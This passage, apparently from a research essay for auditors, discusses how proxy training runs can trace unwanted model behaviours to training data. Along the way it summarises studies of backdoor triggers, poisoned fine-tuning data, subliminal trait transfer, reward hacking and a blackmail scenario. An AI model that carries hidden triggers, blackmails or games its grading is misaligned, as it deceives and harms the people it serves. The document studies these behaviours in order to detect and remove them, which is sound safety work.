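When the auditor does not know which matters, it helps to run both. Write the effect as e(number, share) and suppose that it can only grow as either quantity increases. Then

e(3, 0.03%) ≤ e(300, 0.03%) ≤ e(300, 2.9%)

The middle term is the effect in the full dataset. The random sample gives a lower limit on it and the thinned dataset gives an upper limit, apart from chance variation and any effect of the shorter run. If the limits are far apart, the auditor can train on all the suspect data plus 5%, then 20%, of the other data, and see whether the effect fades as the amount of other data grows.

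This reasoning fails if clean data strengthens the effect, as it did in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still produced no German.

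Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the model can associate German with the task of continuing a list, because that task always occurs with the name Michael in the 5,000 lists. The test questions are about other things, so no German appears. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better clue.

The effect also extends to misbehaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria, under a prompt that asked it to cheat. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under that prompt 6.7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When honest answers under a normal prompt made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7%.

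An auditor who tests a suspect dataset by itself could therefore clear data that does harm in the full mixture. Removing too much of the clean data carries the same risk. In the German experiment, keeping all 5,000 suspect lists and 1% of the clean ones would come close to the condition that produced no German. Clarke and colleagues found the strongest effect when the clean examples matched the poisoned ones in task and format, so an auditor should keep the clean examples that most resemble the suspects and remove unrelated material first. Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example in their fine-tuning datasets with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger, and their finding about the number of poisoned examples may not hold without that contrast.

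The list of suspects also needs to be nearly complete, because thinning removes 99% of any the auditor missed. It is better to list too many than too few, since even 10,000 suspects would be only 1% of the original data.

### What a shortened RL run can predict

In RL, the auditor can save compute by stopping early and extrapolating the curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as training compute increases:

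R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In their largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, excluding the unsettled first 1,500. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the full run of 100,000 GPU-hours levelled off near 0.65. They estimated the ceiling's margin of error at about 0.02, based on three repeats of a smaller run.

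This forecast is impressive, but it required half of the full run. An auditor with only a few per cent of the target run's compute has much less data to extrapolate from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably until a run approaches it. A shorter run supports only a local fit, in which the pass rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

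Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show how hard it is to choose between the two forms. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, one on maths alone and one on maths and coding, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both forms fitted the early data almost perfectly. After step 200, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened out like the S-shaped curve.

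An audit is harder still because it has to estimate the difference between two curves. Suppose treatment and control both start at a pass rate of 20% and have a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1.5, but C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours for the treatment and 4,000 for the control. The treatment leads by almost 10 percentage points after 4,000 GPU-hours, but by only 0.2 points after 100,000. It speeds up learning without changing the ceiling, and an auditor cannot distinguish this from a lasting effect using a short run. The order can even reverse, as Khatri and colleagues found when small batches did better early in training but large ones later overtook them.

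Their forecasts also depend on a stable training recipe. The method they started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and no curve fitted to its earlier progress would have predicted that. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which tested predictions at 10 to 100 times the compute used for fitting, argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments.

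For most audits, the biggest limitation is which outcomes can be forecast reliably. Khatri and colleagues predicted the pass rate on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues tried other outcomes, and their forecasts were reliable for maths and average scores but less so for individual coding and planning tests. A habit such as sycophancy, which the reward does not measure directly, is even less likely to follow the reward curve. The auditor should measure it at several points during the proxy run and treat any gap that is still growing or shrinking at the end as unresolved.

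The sampling problem also applies to rare events in RL. The flawed computer-use episodes that Anthropic suspected in the case of Claude Mythos 5 made up about 0.025% of the total. A proxy run with 10,000 episodes would contain 2.5 of them on average, and none about 8% of the time. The auditor could include the flawed tasks more often, but as in SFT, this would raise their share above that in the original run.

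### Pruned mixture-of-experts models

An auditor can also make each RL step cheaper. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a proxy by removing most of the target model's experts.

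They first run sample text through the model and record which experts the router chooses. For every pair of experts in a layer, they then calculate three distances:

- D_r, the difference between the router weights that determine which tokens each expert receives
- D_c, which is small when the router often chooses both experts for the same token
- D_f, the difference between the average internal representations of the tokens sent to each expert

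A weighted sum combines them:

D = α_r D_r + α_c D_c + α_f D_f, with α_r + α_c + α_f = 1

An algorithm uses D to group the experts into clusters, one for each expert the proxy will have. The researchers keep the most frequently used expert in each cluster, along with its router weights, and delete the others. They do not average or retrain any parameters, so the proxy consists entirely of parts of the original. For DeepSeek-V3.2, keeping 16 of 256 experts per layer reduced the compute for each training step by a factor of about 33.

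To validate the method, Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced two faults into RL training and compared the original Qwen3-30B-A3B with pruned versions. They required the anomalies in the original and pruned models to be of the same type, move in the same direction and follow a similar course over time, but not to be the same size. One fault reduced the numerical precision of a calculation, so the probabilities recorded during text generation no longer matched those computed during training. This mismatch and the model's drift from its starting point changed in the same way in the original and in a proxy that kept 48 of the original's 128 experts. The other fault switched off updates to the model, and the reward largely stopped improving in both versions.

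The second test is weak evidence, because any model stops learning if its parameters never change. The first test is more informative, but a simpler proxy that kept the most frequently used experts also reproduced that fault. A proxy made by merging experts did not train stably. The full method's advantage was mainly that it preserved more of the model's ability, but the losses were still large. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 93.5% to 48.0% with 48 experts and to 86.0% with 64.

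These are engineering faults, and the method has not yet been shown to reproduce learned misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that shrinking a model's components in proportion does not preserve the conditions for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. A pruned proxy is still attractive for audits because it starts with the target's parameters. Before using one, an auditor should check that it shows the suspect behaviour about as often as the target, and that it can still do the tasks RL will train it on.

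### Cheaper training methods

RL takes a lot of compute largely because the model has to generate its own training data. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated responses and the other 16 updated the model. SFT on existing responses avoids most of this computation, but it can have different side effects from RL.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on maths with both RL and SFT. For RL, each model generated about 1.6 million responses over 200 steps. For SFT, each imitated 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After RL, results outside maths were mixed, and on many tests one model improved while the other got worse. After SFT, Gemma got worse across the board outside maths, while Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tests but got worse on many others.

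In one theoretical account, RL strengthens any of the model's existing strategies that earn reward, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in the teacher's examples. The effect of SFT therefore depends on how well the teacher suits the student, which may be why imitating a Qwen model harmed Gemma more. An auditor who uses SFT to study a side effect of RL could instead measure a behavior copied from the teacher.

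Training the proxy on rollouts saved from the target run avoids relying on an outside teacher model, but it still doesn't test why the target model produced those rollouts. In OpenAI's goblin case, SFT on saved outputs could have tested whether those outputs spread the habit of writing about goblins to later models, but not whether the Nerdy reward led to the habit in the first place.

Low-rank adapters save memory by restricting what training can change. Full training adjusts every entry of a weight matrix W. With an adapter, W stays fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

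W′ = W + BA

A rank-16 adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 131,000 numbers to train, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Adapters can learn hidden behaviours, since Clarke and colleagues used them in all their language-model experiments, but they may need more examples than full fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, and suggested that adapters might be one reason. They could not separate this from differences in learning rate and model size, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Until someone tests this directly, finding an effect with adapters is more informative than finding none. An auditor can check by training one treatment and control pair on a small model, once with adapters and once with full fine-tuning.

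### Training the finished model further

Auditors save the most compute when they skip the earlier stages and train the finished model on the suspect data. This assumes that the data has the same effect at the end of training as it had at its original stage.

Souly and colleagues found some support for this in pretraining. They took three checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and near the end. When they trained each on poisoned data at the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor after about four batches.

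In fine-tuning, the position of the poisoned examples did matter. With 100 or more of them, an attack at the end of training worked well, but one at the beginning mostly failed because later clean data gradually removed the backdoor. With only 20, the attack had some effect if it came first and none if it came last. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. A run that further trains the finished model also cannot leave out the suspect data, because the model has already learned from it, so the run shows what a second exposure adds.

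Repeated fine-tuning can be a misleading substitute for pretraining. In a privacy example from König and colleagues, it overstates how much a model leaks from text it saw once in pretraining. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes repetition as one of the strongest influences on whether a model memorises and reproduces text.

Fine-tuning also exaggerates the leak by placing the text last and in a small dataset. Models tend to forget texts they saw early in a single pass through the data, and in the *Hubble* experiments, models memorised sensitive text less when it came early or was part of a larger corpus. Developers who rely on such tests may sacrifice performance to prevent leaks that would hardly have occurred.

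An auditor who trains a finished model on suspect data several times over may learn only that the data can produce the behaviour. To find out whether it did so in the target run, the auditor has to introduce the data at the same stage of training and repeat it as many times as the target run did.

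## Building the comparison run: removing, replacing or adding data

To build the comparison, an auditor can delete the suspect examples from the training data, keep their prompts but replace the responses, or add the suspect examples to a clean dataset. These methods estimate different effects, and in several experiments from 2026 they gave conflicting results for the same data.

### What each comparison estimates

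S is the set of suspect examples, and R is the rest of the training data. S′ pairs the prompts in S with responses from another source. C is a clean dataset that does not produce the behaviour. y(D) is the expected rate of the behaviour after training on dataset D.

| Comparison | Effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | y(R + S) − y(R) | Would the behaviour be rarer if the developers had left these examples out? |
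| Replacement | y(R + S) − y(R + S′) | Would it be rarer if another source had answered these prompts? |
| Addition | y(C + S) − y(C) | Can these examples produce the behaviour in a model that lacks it? |

Removal comes closest to the question most auditors start with. Replacement combines two effects:

y(R + S) − y(R + S′) = [y(R + S) − y(R)] + [y(R) − y(R + S′)]

The first bracket is the removal effect. The second is how much the new responses suppress the behaviour, and it can be large even if the suspect examples had no effect on the model.

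Removing, replacing and adding data give the most conflicting results when several parts of the data are each enough to cause the behaviour. Suppose that a behaviour appears once training pushes the model 3 units towards it, and that datasets A and B each push it by 4. If the auditor removes only A or only B, the other still pushes the model by 4 and the behaviour remains, so these tests wrongly suggest that neither dataset causes it. Adding either dataset to clean data produces the behaviour. Replacing A's responses with ones that push 4 units the other way brings the total to zero, so the behaviour disappears, even though it remained when A was removed.

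Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found something similar in a real model. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to general questions about 45% of the time, up from less than 5%. A random 5% of the examples was enough to produce the full effect. Deleting a random 20% barely changed the rate, even though the whole dataset had raised it by about 40 percentage points.

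However, some examples had more effect than others. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% with the highest influence scores, the rate fell to about 40%. When they removed the 20% with the lowest scores, it rose to almost 55%. The low-scoring examples still made a model misaligned when it trained on them alone, but in the full dataset they seem to have diluted the effect of stronger ones.

### Exchanging Gemini's responses for Olmo's

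*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has the most detailed comparison of removal and replacement. The team concentrated on SFT because of the results in its earlier post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026). There, it applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the resulting models scored much like the production models on a range of safety tests. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families.

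If SFT causes a bad trait, the obvious remedy is to filter out the SFT responses that display it. The team found that this often worked surprisingly poorly, and studied three traits to find out why:

- **Negative emotion.** The researchers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong, and a grading model scores the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** The model summarises documents dated 2026, and the score is the share of 800 prompts on which it doubts that the year is really 2026.
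- **Blackmail.** The score is the share of trials in which the model resorts to blackmail, in a modified version of Anthropic's scenario.

Gemini 3 Flash shows all three traits after SFT, and Olmo 3 does not. The two pipelines differ in their base model, their SFT prompts and the responses to those prompts. The team swaps these step by step to see when a trait disappears.

The researchers first trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on Olmo's prompts and responses. If a trait persists with this data, either pretraining has fixed it in place or neither SFT dataset covers the situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. They then kept Olmo's prompts but took the responses from a Gemini model. A trait that persists in this run cannot depend on Gemini's own SFT prompts. If it appears with Gemini's responses but not with Olmo's, the responses must be responsible, and the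 researchers can mix the two sets of responses to find out which ones matter. They did not try pairing Gemini's own prompts with another model's responses.

All these runs used the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from Olmo's SFT data. The team prepared four sets of responses: Olmo's originals, and new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The team included the last two models, which come from other companies, to check that any difference was not peculiar to Olmo's data.

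Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Flash was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, and largely disappeared when it was trained on Olmo's. The student and the prompts were the same, so the responses must have caused the difference. The results with Kimi and GLM fitted the same pattern. Teachers that showed more of a trait tended to produce students that showed more of it, but the match was loose, as teachers showed more date confusion and less blackmail than their students.

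Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's. After that switch, the choice of teacher made little difference. The team did not determine whether Gemini's SFT data contains frustrated responses to particular prompts or simply does not teach the model how to react when a user keeps rejecting its answers.

### Dropping the same prompts did almost nothing

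To see how much of Gemini's data each trait needed, the team paired a random share of the prompts with Gemini's responses and the rest with Olmo's. Date confusion rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to Gemini's share. Blackmail was noisier and seemed to need fewer Gemini responses. A curve that rises early and then flattens is enough to make removal and addition disagree, because adding a little data to a clean set then changes the trait more than removing a little from the full set.

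The team then chose prompts by content. A grading model picked out those where either model's response had a certain feature:

| Feature of the response | Prompts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 210 |
| Refuses, and the prompt comes from WildGuardMix, a set of safety prompts | 89 |
| Plays a role | 540 |
| Mentions a date | 734 |
| Mentions that it may be in a simulation | 2,327 |

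For most of these sets they did four runs. In two of them, the selected prompts either had Gemini's responses or were left out, and all other prompts had Olmo's responses. The other two runs were the same but with the two models swapped.

Flash became confused about the date when only the 734 date prompts had Gemini's responses, but not when only those prompts had Olmo's and the rest had Gemini's. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 role-playing prompts. But when the team removed these prompts and kept Gemini's responses for all the others, the traits hardly changed.

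The team describes the two sets as both sufficient and necessary for the traits. "Sufficient" is fair, but "necessary" is true only in a special sense, because Flash kept the traits without any of those prompts. The presence of Olmo's responses prevented the traits. For date confusion, a natural reading is that Gemini's other responses still carry some of the tendency, and that examples of a model handling dates correctly override it.

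No other selected set changed date confusion by more than the random mixtures would predict, but almost all of them changed blackmail. In the most striking case, only the 89 WildGuardMix prompts were given Gemini's responses, and all the others were given Olmo's. This raised the blackmail rate, although the 89 prompts made up less than 1% of the data and concerned refusals. An auditor who searched the dataset for blackmail would have had no reason to pick them out.

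### Which explanations survive

The team started with seven explanations for the failure of filtering. The table gives their standing for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Mild forms of the trait escape the filter and generalise to stronger ones | No run isolated such examples | Open |
| Subliminal learning: the responses carry a hidden signal unrelated to their content | The traits passed between models with different starting parameters | Weakened |
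| SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what pretraining taught it about Gemini | The three traits responded differently to the same exchanges | Simple forms weakened |
| The model infers from all its SFT data what kind of assistant it is, and that kind of assistant has the trait | The traits grew with the share of Gemini's responses | Open, with mild support |
| The SFT prompts do not cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | The same prompts gave different results with different responses | Largely ruled out |
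| Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | The same | Largely ruled out |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no SFT data could prevent it | Olmo's responses prevented it | Ruled out |

Two facts count against subliminal learning. First, Anthropic demonstrated the effect by fine-tuning a student from the same initial model as its teacher, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not share an initial model. Anthropic's student picked up its teacher's traits from number sequences, code or maths reasoning, even after the researchers had filtered out every reference to the traits. Second, the students here did not simply copy their teachers' levels of each trait, as a uniform transfer would predict.

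The main remaining explanations are that the model learns the trait from mild examples of it, or that it infers a character who has the trait. The experiments cannot distinguish the two, because under either one the trait would remain after a filter removed only its clearest examples.

DeepMind calls the results "preliminary". One weakness is that Olmo 3 may avoid blackmail only because it lacks the ability. It almost never noted in its reasoning that blackmail was possible, so its low score is weak evidence about its values. This matters less because the main comparison is between Gemini 3 Flash students trained on different responses. The student trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, and when it did notice, it had the lowest blackmail rate.

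### The same test on open models

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with models anyone can download. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmails in nearly every trial of the version of the scenario he used. He trained Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter chat model from another developer, on Gemma's responses to 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 25.8%, averaged over three seeds.

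He then deleted the 844 prompts that involved role play, and the blackmail rate was 26.2%. When he instead kept those prompts but replaced their responses with ones from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, the rate fell to 8.7%. In the equation above, the removal effect was −0.4 percentage points and the replacement effect was 17.1, so the suppressing effect of the new responses was 17.5. Replacing the responses reduced the blackmail, but its source was still somewhere in the other 19,156 examples.

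Conmy found the same thing in another experiment by adding data. Qwen3.5-9B denies well-documented facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors. Conmy trained Llama 3.2 3B on Qwen's responses to the Olmo prompts, of which only 4 in 20,000 touched on sensitive Chinese topics. Even with those four removed, the student denied about 35% of the facts in the test, compared with 1% before training. He then added 660 new prompts about China. The student denied 48% of the facts when trained with Qwen's responses to them, and about 5% with an honest teacher's responses. The added examples could greatly raise or lower the denial rate, but the student had already learned to deny facts without any examples like them.

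Conmy also tested the idea that a student misbehaves because it believes it is the teacher. He removed every Gemma response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, then trained a Qwen model on the rest. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but showed just as much negative emotion. Unlike DeepMind, he found that the teacher affected this trait, with students of Gemma showing more negative emotion than a student of Llama on the same prompts. The two studies used different students and teachers, and neither explains the discrepancy.

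### A case where removal worked

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B to specific training data and greatly reduced it by removing that data. The model refused harmful requests after SFT, but DPO accidentally led it to comply often when the request came with a formatting instruction. For example, after DPO, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of attempts when the prompt added "no more than 50 words".

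The researchers looked for preference pairs that would push the model in the same direction as this change. They collected 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied, and measured the SFT model's average internal activations, h, as it processed each response. The behaviour then has the direction

b = average over the 150 prompts of [h(DPO model's response) − h(SFT model's response)]

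and each preference pair i has the direction

dᵢ = h(preferred responseᵢ) − h(rejected responseᵢ)

They ranked all 378,000 pairs by the cosine similarity between b and dᵢ, which is high when the two directions align. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Xiao and Aranguri then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint with altered data. They tested the new models on 120 prompts from real conversations, separate from the 150 they had used to build the ranking. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by a gradient-based method or by a language model that scored toxicity reduced them less, though those two methods did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Scores for maths and instruction following held up, and the model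 became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%. Swapping is a form of replacement, so this reduction combines the effects of removing the original pairs and adding counterexamples. Removal accounts for 63 of the 78 points and the counterexamples for the other 15, whereas in Conmy's blackmail experiment the counterexamples accounted for the whole effect.

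The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that contained a response from any of four models, out of the 20 that had written the data. This figure probably overstates how well the method works, because each way of ranking the pairs picked out a different four models, and 84% is the result for the best set. Dropping four models also removed far more data. If each pair contained responses from two of the 20 models chosen at random, about 37% of the pairs would be removed.

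### Why removal works for some behaviours

The results may differ because Goodfire studied DPO and DeepMind studied SFT. Each DPO preference pair contrasts two responses to the same prompt, so a pair that rewards compliance may be easier to find than an SFT response with a faint trace of a trait. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Olmo 3's sycophancy also arose in DPO, and Blank and colleagues could not remove it with a similar method.

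How widely the cause of a behaviour is spread through the data seems to matter more. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tested this on seven behaviours of Olmo 3 7B, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained adapters on 25,000 SFT examples, used several methods to rank the examples by how responsible they seemed for each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For six of the seven behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% that seemed most responsible did not make the model use the phrase less.

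Their methods did work when the cause was concentrated. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language model asked to find the harmful examples identified 97% of them, and removing its 6,000 top choices brought the rate to zero.

Refusing harmful requests, the counterpart of the behaviour that Goodfire traced, was the only behaviour of Olmo 3 that Rosser and Lee could filter out. When they trained the model on coding problems alone, every behaviour except refusal appeared to some degree. Refusal returned when they added the examples with the highest refusal scores to the coding data. These results suggest that almost any set of assistant responses is enough to bring out the other behaviours, so no small set is necessary for them, whereas refusal needs examples of refusing.

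Rosser and Lee suspect that the other behaviours were already present in the model before SFT, as part of an assistant character that any SFT data would bring out. As this explanation predicts, filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint, which had seen less assistant-like text. However, the model from their low-compute SFT run gave a usable assistant answer only about half the time, compared with 98% for the released model, so some of the measured changes may reflect how often the model answered properly.

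Goodfire's later work also found that narrow causes are easier to remove. *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) analysed the preference data for Olmo 3 and traced a loss of safety partly to pairs that rewarded compliance when a harmful request was framed as fiction. Correcting for these pairs restored the refusals. The same approach only partly reduced two other habits the model had learned from the data: inventing web links and flattering users who asked nonsensical physics questions. In the accompanying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training data. For broad, diffuse traits, excluding the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable than changing the prompts, the reward or the model's internal activity during training.

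Removal should work best for a behaviour that appears only when the data contains a recognisable kind of example. An auditor can test this quickly by training on a part of the data that should be irrelevant to the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did with coding. If the behaviour still appears, removing a few suspect examples is unlikely to eliminate it.

### Making the control fair

The treatment and control should differ only in the suspect ingredient, but changing the data usually changes other things too.

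**Both runs should use the same prompts where possible.** Replacement ensures this, but filtering does not. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a filter that removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the responses from teachers with three different unsafe traits, and almost none from the control teachers. Of 60 prompts, only 22, 52 and 38 remained for the unsafe teachers, while all 60 remained for the controls. The students therefore differed in their prompts as well as their teachers, and which prompts survived might itself carry information about the trait. The auditor can avoid this by training the control only on the prompts that survived in the treatment.

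**Both students should train on about the same number of tokens.** If two teachers answer the same 10,000 prompts, and one averages 3,000 tokens per response while the other averages 1,000, one student trains on 30 million tokens and the other on 10 million. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that students also inherit the length of their teacher's reasoning. This can affect later test scores. The auditor can generate several responses per prompt and choose those that bring the totals close together. Checking whether length explains the outcome also helps. Conmy did this by dividing his negative-emotion scores by output length, and Gemma's students still scored higher than Llama's.

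Removing examples also reduces the number of training steps. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to make up the difference and got nearly the same results. This suggests that the missing steps mattered little in their experiment, but an auditor who removes a large part of the data should repeat the check.

**A removal experiment should include a random-removal arm.** This run loses as many examples as the treatment, and preferably as many tokens, but they are chosen at random. In Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice, removing half the data according to EK-FAC scores reduced misalignment from 18.7% to 12.2%, while removing a random half reduced it to 13.9%. Without the random arm, the whole drop could have been attributed to the scores, when almost three quarters of it came from having less data of any kind, harmful examples included.

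Replacement needs a random comparison arm for the same reason, in which the new teacher answers an equal number of randomly chosen prompts. DeepMind's random mixtures served this purpose.

**The auditor should check that the model can still do the task.** *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that training on another model's responses often makes the student less capable, apparently because it forces the student into an unfamiliar style of reasoning. A lower blackmail rate after replacement might mean only that the model can no longer follow the scenario. Checking for this means measuring general ability in every arm and, as DeepMind did, how often the model notices the opportunity to misbehave. One of Rosser and Lee's removal runs appeared to stop the model from citing ethical theories, but the run had failed to turn the model into an assistant, and all the model's other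 behaviours were near their levels before SFT.

For the 540 role-playing prompts in DeepMind's data, a full set of runs would look like this:

| Arm | The 540 suspect prompts | The other 9,460 prompts | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | Gemini's responses | Gemini's responses | – |
| Removal | Deleted | Gemini's responses | Random removal |
| Random removal | Gemini's responses | 540 deleted at random, Gemini's responses to the rest | Full data |
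| Replacement | Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Random replacement |
| Random replacement | Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses to 540 at random, Gemini's to the rest | Full data |
| Clean data | Olmo's responses | Olmo's responses | Full data |
| Addition | Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Random addition |
| Random addition | Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses to 540 at random, Olmo's to the rest | Clean data |

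Each arm also needs several seeds. An auditor who cannot run all eight arms could start with full data, removal, random removal and replacement. If removal reduces the behaviour no more than random removal does, but replacement eliminates it, the auditor has found a way to suppress the behaviour and should look for its cause in the rest of the data.

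## Whether data effects keep their order in larger models

A fair comparison shows how the suspect data affects the proxy model. To conclude anything about the target model, the auditor has to assume that at least part of the result holds at full size.

The weakest assumption is that an effect has the same sign in the proxy and the target. For example, if removing a dataset makes the proxy blackmail less often, it also makes the target blackmail less often. A stronger assumption is that several effects have the same order in both models, so the dataset that matters most in the proxy also matters most in the target. The strongest is that each effect has the same size in both. If the effects keep their sizes, they also keep their order. If they keep their order, they also keep their signs, as long as the ranking includes the control, with an effect of zero.

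| What the auditor wants to conclude about the target | What has to carry over |
|---|---|
| The suspect data made the behaviour more common | Sign |
| Dataset A contributed more than dataset B | Order |
| Without the data, the rate would have been below 5% | Size |
| The data played no important part | Size |

The last row is easy to get wrong. An effect near zero in the proxy rules out a problem with the data only if the effect is also near zero in the target, which is a claim about the size of the effect.

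### Evidence from pretraining

Most tests of these assumptions come from pretraining, where developers need to choose datasets without training a large model on each. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models on 10 datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. The reference model had 760 million parameters and the smallest proxy had 40 million. Smaller models also trained on proportionally less text, so a proxy with 57 million parameters used about 1/175 of the reference model's compute.

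The researchers measured each model's loss (how badly it predicts text) on six test sets, then checked whether the datasets that gave a low loss in the proxy also did so in the reference. When the proxies used 175 times less compute than the reference, their losses were generally highly correlated with the reference's. The 40-million-parameter proxies used 370 times less compute, and their losses still correlated well on four of the test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions.

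On some tests, the proxies' losses predicted the reference model's losses even though the proxies' answers were no better than chance. This partly gets around the problem of proxies that are too weak to show a behaviour. Even if a proxy never writes a blackmail email, the auditor can measure how much probability it assigns to one and whether the suspect data raises that probability.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether small models can identify which training examples matter to a large one. They did this with image classifiers, using the gradient-based method TRAK. For a given test image, TRAK assigns each training example i a weight wᵢ. The predicted loss after training on a subset D of the data is the sum of the weights in it:

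predicted loss(D) = Σ wᵢ, over all i in D

To score the weights, the researchers draw many random subsets, train a model on each, and rank the subsets by predicted and by actual loss. The score is the rank correlation between the two rankings, averaged over test images. It is 1 if the weights put the subsets in the right order and 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the actual order.

Weights from the largest ImageNet classifier scored 0.21 at predicting that classifier's own losses. Weights from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller did almost as well, scoring at least 0.19. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute these low scores to the limits of current attribution methods and to chance differences between training runs, which no method can predict.

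Proxies could not be shrunk as far when the researchers used them to select pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter language model. The selected data always beat random data, but the benefit began to fall once the proxy used only about a quarter of the target's compute. Picking good examples out of a large pool seems to need a proxy closer to the target in compute than comparing whole datasets does.

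### How often a small model picks the right dataset

A high correlation across 10 very different datasets still leaves room for similar datasets to change places. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured this directly. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Their main measure is decision accuracy:

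decision accuracy = pairs of corpora for which the small and large models agree on the winner ÷ all pairs

The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and guessing would order half of them correctly. Models with 150 million parameters gave the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models for about 80% of the pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that this measure, called decision accuracy, is a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

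Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from models of several sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. In principle, extrapolation has an advantage, because a ranking at one size cannot predict that one corpus will overtake another. The trends often did cross, but the researchers could not easily distinguish real crossings from noise.

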